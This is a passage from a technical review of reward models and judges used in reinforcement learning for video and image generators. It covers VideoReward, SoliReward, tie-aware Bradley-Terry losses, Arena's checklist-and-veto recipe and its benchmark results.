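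Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on such faults in *IsoVRBench* by changing one property of a generated clip at a time. In one test, they kept only 8 to 12 frames and repeated each one until the next kept frame. In another, they cut the clip into six segments and shuffled them. People picked the original 93% of the time in the first test and 100% in the second, while VideoReward picked it 71.6% and 60.8% of the time.

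Using more frames helped with stutter. VideoReward's accuracy rose by 24.6 points from its four-frame result to 82.3% at its best setting, and GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, gained 18.9 points. On shuffled clips, 11 models gained an average of only 1.5 points, and GPT-4.1 became 6.6 points less accurate. Sparse sampling therefore explains much of the difficulty with stutter but little of that with the order of events.

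The spacing of the frames matters too. If a scorer always takes ten frames, they are 0.3 seconds apart in a three-second clip and 0.6 seconds apart in a six-second one, so the same walk looks twice as fast in the longer clip. Liu and colleagues found that sampling frames at a fixed interval gave much better judgements of motion than sampling a fixed number.

### VideoReward's three scores

Liu and colleagues used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. They then formed 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two generators for the same prompt. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing the better clip or declaring a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. A reviewer settled disagreements.

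The reward model is a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, that outputs a score at each of three markers in its input. Each score can depend only on what precedes its marker. The markers for visual and motion quality come before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect those two scores. Only the text score can reflect whether the prompt asked for a blurred or motionless scene.

Scoring visual quality, motion and text match separately shows trade-offs that an average would hide. When Liu and colleagues steered a generator using only the visual and motion scores, VideoReward scored the steered clips higher on motion 93% of the time but higher on text match only 27% of the time.

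The same annotators also rated each clip from 1 to 5, which let the team compare training losses. The table gives preference accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, the team's benchmark of about 26,500 pairs.

| Training loss | Overall, without ties | Motion, without ties | Motion, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the ratings | 70.2% | 65.6% | 61.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | 73.5% | 59.4% |
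| Bradley-Terry with ties | 73.4% | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| The same, with three separate markers | 73.6% | 74.7% | 66.0% |

Learning from comparisons instead of ratings improved motion accuracy by 8 points when ties were left out. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often tell which of two clips is better even when they give both the same rating. Adding ties to the loss mainly helped the model recognise them.

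### High scores for still clips

VideoReward's annotators were told to penalise still scenes, but its motion score can favour them. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each edited video they tested. Two held frames for different lengths of time, and the third froze on the first frame throughout. VideoReward's motion score averaged −0.65 for the originals and −0.13 for the frozen clips. An altered version got the highest motion score in 98% of cases and the highest overall score in 76%, compared with 75% expected from random scoring. In a separate study, people preferred the original to the held versions in 96% to 98% of votes.

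These results conflict with those of Li, He and colleagues, who found that the same motion score was right on most pairs with held frames. The clips may explain the difference, because Li, Gao and colleagues used the output of eight editing systems. If those edits flickered, holding frames would also have removed a visible fault.

Human choices may contribute to the bias. According to *DenseDPO* (2025), annotators tend to prefer a clean slow-motion clip to a lively one with artefacts. A generator's clips can therefore be preferred more often if they contain less motion, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes.

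In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), training against VideoReward alone reduced dynamic degree, the percentage of clips with substantial movement, from 54.2% to 2.8%. Using HPSv3 for visual quality raised the overall benchmark score but left dynamic degree at 5.6%. Adding a reward for measured movement raised dynamic degree to 75.0%.

However, generators can respond differently. Li, Gao and colleagues trained two generators against a composite score that included consistency between frames. Movement fell by 61% in one and rose by 19% in the other, though the second result comes from only eight source videos.

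The paper's own reward model takes the differences between successive frames as an extra input. It learns from Bradley-Terry pairs, each made up of an original video and a version with held frames or artificial jitter. It never ranked an altered version first in the main test, and movement changed by only 1% and 9% in the two generators trained against it. Without the extra input, it detected the mildest alteration only 47% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula was the same in both cases, so the weakness came from the network's inputs and training data.

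### A tie between two equally good clips

Suppose annotators call two clips a tie, but the reward model scores them 3 and 1. Plain Bradley-Terry training on wins and losses leaves out the pair, so nothing in that comparison closes the gap. The version with ties gives a tie its own probability. If $d$ is clip A's score minus clip B's,

$$P(A)=\sigma(d-\log\theta),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-\log\theta),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B)$$

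The constant $\theta$ must be above 1, and larger values make ties more likely. Liu and colleagues set it to 5. (Their printed formula for A's probability attaches $\theta$ to the wrong score, so the three probabilities would not add up to 1.)

Two clips with equal scores then have a 67% chance of a tie and a 17% chance each of winning. If their scores differ by 2, the chance of a tie is 38%. The loss for a tied pair is $-\log P(\text{tie})$, which is 0.98 at a gap of 2 and 0.41 at a gap of zero. Its gradient with respect to the gap is $P(A)-P(B)$, or 0.57 at a gap of 2, so training pulls the scores together until they are equal.

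### Pass, fail and the spike argument

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler labels. Annotators see one clip at a time and mark it pass or fail for physical plausibility, malformed subjects and match to the prompt. The training set has 250,000 clips. In a trial with five annotators, two people agreed on 77% of pass/fail labels but only 55% of comparisons. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the paper's chance-corrected values imply that chance alone would produce 55% agreement on pass/fail labels and 30% on comparisons. The corrected agreement was 0.49 for pass/fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons.

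Any passing clip can then form a training pair with any failing one, even if they have different prompts. For prompts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the prompt-dependent shift $b(c)$ no longer cancels and the score gap includes $b(c_1)-b(c_2)$, so the labels help put all prompts on one scale. The quality of that scale is limited by how consistently annotators judge clips across easy and hard prompts.

Pairing across prompts also creates a shortcut. If clips of gymnasts fail more often than clips of landscapes, the network can reduce its loss by giving every gymnast clip a low score. That does not help it rank two clips from the same gymnast prompt, as RL requires. Lian and colleagues report nearly equal accuracy from training on pairs with different prompts (79.5%) and pairs with the same prompt (79.2%), measured on physics and deformity in clips from unfamiliar generators. In practice, pairing across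 prompts lets developers use prompts for which they have only one clip.

Lian and colleagues' main argument concerns differences among the passing clips. Pass–fail pairs push the two groups apart but place no limit on differences within the passing group. One passing clip might score far above the others because of an irrelevant feature, such as a plain background, and a generator trained by RL would learn to reproduce that feature. To flatten such spikes, they add 150,000 pairs of passing clips to 350,000 pass–fail pairs, and give each passing pair the loss

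$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is 1.13 when the two scores differ by 2 and 0.69 when they are equal. It counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, as PickScore's training already did for images. The choice of which pairs to tie is new. Lian and colleagues leave out pairs of failing clips, because one may be much more deformed than the other, and they recommend tying passing clips only where a pass implies the same quality.

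The next table applies the argument to an invented group of four clips. The last one has the plain background.

| | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, plain background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without tied pairs | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score with tied pairs | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Advantage | −1.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

With tied pairs in training, the generator learns mainly to avoid the failure, but only if the group contains a failing clip. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small gap in scores count as much as a large one, so scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.2 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 4. Groups in which every clip passes should become more common as the generator improves.

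### SoliReward's results after training

Lian and colleagues used DanceGRPO, a group-relative method, to train HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, against several rewards. The first three columns of results come from VBench-2.0, an automatic benchmark. Human fidelity combines anatomy, clothing and identity, where identity means that a person looks like the same person throughout the clip.

| Reward | Human fidelity | Anatomy | Identity | VideoReward motion score |
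|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.746 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward's motion score | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.836 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward, no tied pairs | 0.869 | 0.915 | 0.786 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward, all tied pairs | 0.870 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward, passing pairs tied | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.33 |

Tying the passing pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but made a larger difference to the generator. About 80% of the generator's gain in human fidelity came from identity and most of the rest from clothing. Anatomy, which is closer to what the deformity labels measure, hardly changed.

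Identity is easier to preserve when a person moves less, and Li, Gao and colleagues showed that VideoReward's motion score can rise as movement disappears. Lian and colleagues did not report how much the clips moved or have people compare the trained generators, so some of the gain could come from reduced movement. The VideoReward baseline also looks weak. Training a generator directly on a score would normally raise that score the most, yet VideoReward's motion score rose by 0.43 when the generator was trained on SoliReward and by only 0.26 when it was trained on the motion score itself.

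SoliReward adds a scoring layer that combines information from several depths of the VLM. When Lian and colleagues used the probability of "yes" instead, human fidelity was 0.867 without tied pairs and 0.886 when passing pairs were included as ties. In both designs, adding the tied pairs helped more than changing the output type.

### Generative judges for video

Li, He and colleagues compared both families on their altered clips. The table counts ties as mistakes.

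| Scorer | Type | Shuffled | Held frames | One detail of the prompt changed | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Scalar model for video | 60.8% | 71.6% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| PickScore | Scalar model for images | 45.0% | 54.2% | 78.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 58.9% | 64.7% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Prompted judge | 57.1% | 60.8% | 74.2% | 69.3% |
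| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | Trained judge | 47.7% | 49.5% | 78.9% | 68.4% |
| VideoScore2 | Trained judge that reasons first | 38.2% | 35.9% | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| People | | 100% | 93% | 98% | 96.4% |

VideoReward did best on average despite its small network. VideoScore2 scored 27% of pairs as ties, and its average rises to 64.8% when ties are left out. The two prompted judges rated each clip alone from eight frames, so they might do better if they compared clips directly and saw more frames. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer VLMs may outperform it.

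Benchmarks based on human votes give a different order. UnifiedReward models lead on both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, which uses older and shorter clips. VideoReward comes third on VideoGen-RewardBench and seventh on GenAI-Bench. But Li, He and colleagues found that the names of the two generators alone predict 74% to 78% of the labels in such benchmarks. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that DeQA, a still-image measure, reached 67.9% on VideoGen-RewardBench when averaged over sampled frames. A scorer can therefore do well by recognising the stronger generator or the cleaner frames. Recognising the generator doesn't help in RL, where every clip in a group comes from the same one.

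Work on judges in 2026 has turned to explicit criteria. *FIRM-Video* (2026) builds a judge's training data from checklists, and *RewardVerse* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM to score by rubric and uses it as an RL reward. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) also uses rubrics, but for physics simulations a program checks whether the motion is correct, allowing a 10% error. *VA-Judger* (2026) extends reasoning judges to video with sound and reports that training against its judge improved perceived quality.

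### What carries over from images

There is also evidence from video that training data can repair a scalar model. Li, He and colleagues trained a model with VideoReward's design on 160,000 altered pairs and no human preferences. They then trained three copies of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, each with a different reward model: this one, VideoReward, and a version of VideoReward also trained on the altered pairs. In a three-way human study, the generators won 55.4%, 43.3% and 51.2% of their comparisons, respectively. All three reward models were scalar, so the study does not compare scalar models with generative judges.

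Image reward models transfer less well to video. PickScore did well on the altered clips when the fault was visible in single frames, but no better than chance on shuffled clips. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) applied ImageReward to random frames during training, and the generator's degree of motion fell by more than 10 points.

None of these studies trains the same video generator once against a scalar preference model and once against a separate generative judge, under equal conditions, and then has people compare the results. SoliReward's test of the "yes" probability comes closest, but it relies on automatic measures. In RewardDance, people compared the RL-trained video generator with the generator before RL, not with one trained against a scalar model.

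The tests on unusual requests and divided tastes also have no video counterparts. A simple first test would be a prompt for a motionless lake, since VideoReward's motion score cannot take the prompt into account.

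## Using a preference score and a judge together

A preference score reflects what people like about an image, and a judge can check whether the image contains what the user asked for, so each could correct the other's mistakes if developers use both. Ban and colleagues tested this idea in Arena's October 2026 training recipe. Their reward adds Arena's Bradley-Terry score to the scores from two checklists, and detectors cancel part of the preference score when they find a known exploit.

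### Each reward alone

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, against a preference score alone. The score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Arena's preference model as the reward, the best checkpoint had a win rate of 0.507 against the original generator. With PickScore, the trained generator was behind the original from the first checkpoint evaluated.

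Both versions lost most comparisons on prompt faithfulness and did worse as training went on, but the version trained on Arena's score still looked at least as good as the original.

Training on the faithfulness checklist alone did more harm, with a win rate of 0.366. The images lost detail, and some lost the style or scenery specified in the prompt.

Combining rewards does not always help either. The recipe Zheng and colleagues released with DiffusionNFT mixes PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, and adds automatic checks of objects and text in some stages. It reached only 0.290 on Arena's prompts, well below the result with the preference score alone.

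### A second checklist and its gate

Arena's earlier recipe, which combines a preference score with the faithfulness checklist, did better, at 0.589, but it sometimes cluttered the picture. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam rising from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects make the requested ones easier for the judge to recognise. The checklist does not deduct points for extra objects.

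They therefore added a constraint checklist of questions about whether the image is free of things the user didn't want. Some questions come from explicit instructions, such as "no background". Others cover the requested style or any prominent object that the prompt didn't mention.

When they applied this checklist to every prompt, it also removed harmless detail and turned one background into a flat white field. So Gemini labels each training prompt in advance:

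- **Strict:** "top down pixel trader space ship with no background"
- **Neutral:** a scene of Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry, with the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market
- **Open:** "cat in red moccasins"

The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. Two of the authors labelled 400 prompts, and their labels matched Gemini's on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. However, they considered 20 of the 120 prompts that Gemini had labelled strict to be neutral or open. The constraint reward could therefore, for about one in six of the prompts it applies to, discourage additions that the user would have accepted.

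The two kinds of reward aren't fully independent, because Qwen3.6-27B answers the checklist questions and Arena's preference model is a fine-tuned version of the same VLM. Both rewards may miss a flaw that Qwen3.6-27B can't detect.

### Two exploits and a veto

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the generator trained with these three rewards and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. For example, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph.

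Each of the two exploits has its own detector question, and Qwen3.6-27B answers both. The text detector checks each image without comparing it to another. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style. It compares the new image with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from one image how much realism is too much. The pair is presented in both orders.

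The software first normalises each reward by subtracting its mean over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_{\text{pref}}$ is an image's normalised preference score, the veto changes it to

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(0,\,z_{\text{pref}})$$

where $v$ is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A positive preference score becomes zero, and a negative one stays the same. The total reward is

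$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{constr}}$ are the normalised checklist scores, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others.

One of Arena's strict prompts is for a round, ultra-modern YouTube channel logo with no background. The table gives invented scores for three images.

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraint | Total without veto | Total with veto |
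|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic logo | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Good flat logo | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Weak flat logo | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The veto moves the photorealistic logo from 0.83 above the group's mean to 0.17 below it, so training makes such images slightly less likely instead of more likely. The photorealistic logo still outranks the weak flat one, because the veto treats a detected exploit as average in appeal and adds no further penalty.

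The veto's strength also depends on the prompt. Bradley-Terry training leaves a prompt's overall score level undetermined, and normalising over a batch of 48 prompts doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Suppose the preference model scored each of the same three images 2 points lower, at −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9. Because none of these scores is positive, the veto would have no effect and the photorealistic logo would win again. Normalising the preference score within each prompt's group would avoid this problem.

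Ban and colleagues used the detectors' verdicts as a veto so that the generator would earn no separate reward for avoiding an exploit. When they instead added the verdicts as another reward, the win rate was 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore as the preference model, the win rates were 0.419 for the added reward and 0.571 for the veto. They attribute the difference to the added reward giving the generator a new target to exploit.

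Normalisation may also have contributed. If 95% of the images in a batch pass a detector and the software normalises the detector's verdicts like the other rewards, a failure scores −4.4. One rare fault could then outweigh all of an image's other rewards.

### How much each part added

The table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. Gemini-3.5-flash judged every pair in both orders, using instructions that Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images.

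| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Constraints added on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Constraints added on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| The same, with the veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
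| Average of the last two generators' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Adding the faithfulness checklist to the preference score helped in all four columns of the paper's table. The evidence for the constraint checklist is more mixed. With Gemini, it added 5.3 points when combined with Arena's preference model but only 0.4 with PickScore, while with GPT-5.4 it added 0.4 and 7.4. (The paper's text gives Gemini's gains as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which doesn't match the table.) Applying the constraints only to strict prompts worked better in every column than applying them to all prompts.

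Using the detectors as a veto gave a much higher overall win rate than adding them as a reward, but no higher than leaving them out. The veto may still have changed which faults remained. Clean text was the main reason for 9% of the generator's wins with the veto and 3% without it, and faithfulness for 16% and 9%. Counting garbled text and photorealistic drift before and after adding the veto would test this more directly.

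The two generators also often failed on different prompts. The one trained without the veto clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the one trained with it on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two generators' learned weight changes, which took no further training. The result scored 0.660, compared with 0.644 for averaging two checkpoints from the veto run. With PickScore, the gap was larger, at 0.626 to 0.561.

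Each result comes from a single training run. The reported 95% intervals, about 2.5 points either way, reflect variation from the choice of prompts but not between runs, so differences of 1 or 2 points, such as the gain from weight averaging with Arena's model, could be due to chance.

Choosing the best checkpoint also favours the trained generators. Gemini judged five checkpoints from each run, and Ban and colleagues reported the best one's result on the same 1,000 prompts used to choose it. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller, since the checkpoints share prompts. Other Gemini models wrote the checklists and labelled the prompts, and Gemini-3.5-flash itself filtered the training prompts and expanded the test prompts before generation. The recipe may therefore partly suit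 the features that affect Gemini's judgements.

A second set of 791 prompts, from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, avoids the selection problem because Ban and colleagues had already chosen the checkpoints. On these prompts, preference alone scored 0.527, preference with faithfulness 0.556, the gated mixture 0.563 and the averaged weights 0.601. The order is the same, but the gated mixture's lead over preference alone shrank from 13.5 points to 3.6. Ban and colleagues think this is because the benchmark's prompts are simpler, so there is less for checklists to correct.

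The recipe seems to work without Arena's 5 million votes. With PickScore and only 1,000 training prompts, the averaged weights reached 0.615 with Gemini as the judge and 0.604 with GPT-5.4. Ban and colleagues plan to release those prompts, so other teams should be able to check this result.

### Where the two judges disagree

Ban and colleagues also trained Ideogram-4, a 9.3-billion-parameter generator known for rendering text well. Training damaged this ability, so they added a text reward to every run, including the ones they call preference only. A VLM transcribes the text in the image without seeing the prompt. An exact match contributes 50% of the reward, similarity to the requested text 30%, and the share of requested words that appear 20%. If the image says "Back at fiive" instead of "Back at five", it scores about 0.42 out of 1, so a small spelling mistake removes more than half the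 reward.

| Training reward, all with the text reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| Constraints added on strict prompts only | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 both rated Ideogram-4 worse after training on preference and better after training on the full mixture. For the middle row, training with Arena's model and the faithfulness checklist, Gemini rated the generator worse (0.401) but GPT-5.4 rated it better (0.579). With PickScore, the disagreement is reversed.

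A gap of 18 points on the same images is far too large to be sampling error. Both judges are strong VLMs, and a developer using only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about that run. Ban and colleagues report no human votes for the run, so it is unclear which judge's result was correct.

### Live votes

Arena then tested the trained generators in blind votes on its public leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 before training, 1190.3 with the gated mixture and 1202.1 with the averaged weights. The final gain of 69 Elo points means winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. The margins of error are 14 points for the original and 13 for the final version, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the 12-point difference between the two trained versions is within the margin of error, so the votes don't confirm that weight averaging helps.

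The original model's low score may exaggerate the improvement. On 5 June, Arena's leaderboard (2026) listed an open Black Forest Labs model, probably FLUX.2-dev, at 1150 ± 5. Measured from that score, the gain would be 52 points. Ban and colleagues' baseline is the fairer comparison because they ran it with the same settings as the trained versions, but its score is less certain.

Ideogram-4's score rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which made it the highest-rated open model. It remained far behind the best proprietary model, which scored 1385 in June.

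These votes are also a rough check on the two VLM judges. The next table shows the Elo gains as win rates, under the assumption that Arena deployed the versions trained with its own preference model.

| Generator | Live votes | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, gated mixture | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged weights | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Ideogram-4, gated mixture | 53% | 55% | 62% |

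GPT-5.4 was closer to the voters on FLUX.2-dev, and Gemini was closer on Ideogram-4. The comparison isn't exact, because the leaderboard uses different prompts and compares each generator with many others.

The live result is the strongest evidence that the recipe improved the images, because people judged them blind. It is weaker evidence of why they improved, because Ban and colleagues report no live scores for generators trained on preference alone, on the faithfulness checklist alone or with the veto alone. The claim that the two kinds of reward complement each other therefore still depends on VLM judges.

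All six authors work at Arena, which supplied the training votes and prompts and runs the leaderboard. Blind voting limits favouritism, but a model trained on Arena's votes should do especially well with Arena's voters. Other audiences can rank the same generators differently. In June, the untrained Ideogram-4 led FLUX.2-dev by only 11 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, compared with about 54 on Arena's. An independent vote on the trained generators would show how much of the gain holds with other voters.

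### Four VLM rewards in WeLM-Image

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, also separates appeal from faithfulness but uses VLMs for both. Four of them score each image during RL:

- **Alignment:** a judge checks the image against a rubric written from the prompt. It sees all the images for a prompt together, which makes small differences easier to detect.
- **Aesthetics:** a scorer rates composition, lighting, colour and texture, and a separate detector looks for malformed bodies and objects.
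- **Text:** a judge looks for wrong or illegible text, using a model trained to spot damaged letters and Chinese characters. Where text would be out of place, it penalises any text at all.
- **Naturalness:** a judge looks for signs of AI generation, such as plastic-looking skin and repeated patterns.

The aesthetic scorer starts as a pairwise judge, a VLM that the team trained to compare two images and give its verdict, the visual evidence and a score for each aspect. This judge compares each image with several others made for the same prompt, and software combines the results into one score. A second VLM learns to predict that score from a single image in one pass. The result works much like a scalar preference model, since it gives each image one number that reflects many comparisons, but the training includes reasons as well as choices.

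Tencent's team normalises each reward within the group of images for one prompt, which removes the prompt-level differences that affect Arena's veto. It also sets the weights by type of prompt, while Arena weights its rewards equally. For example, it gives more weight to text for posters, and to aesthetics and malformed bodies for portraits. Weighting by prompt type could also matter for illustrations, because a reward for natural textures might encourage the drift to photorealism that Arena found.

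For image editing, the report multiplies where Arena adds:

$$r_{\text{edit}} = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q)$$

$r_P$ measures whether the edit follows the instruction, $r_C$ whether the rest of the image stays the same, and $r_Q$ visual quality, all from 0 to 1. If a user asks for a red car to become blue and the generator returns the photograph unchanged, $r_C$ and $r_Q$ may both be 1, but $r_P$ is 0, which makes the reward 0. In Arena's sum, however, a high preference score can offset a failure to follow the instruction.

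WeLM-Image scored 7.56 on PRISM-Bench, an automatic benchmark, higher than the other open generators in the report's comparison, including the untrained FLUX.2-dev at 7.39. That score reflects the model's architecture and training data as well as its rewards, so it doesn't show whether four VLM rewards work better than Arena's mixture. The design does suggest another reason Arena's mixture may work, which is that it scores appeal and faithfulness separately, whether or not the appeal score uses the Bradley-Terry formula. To test this, a team could keep Arena's checklists and replace only its preference model with a scorer like Tencent's, then compare both versions in a blind vote.
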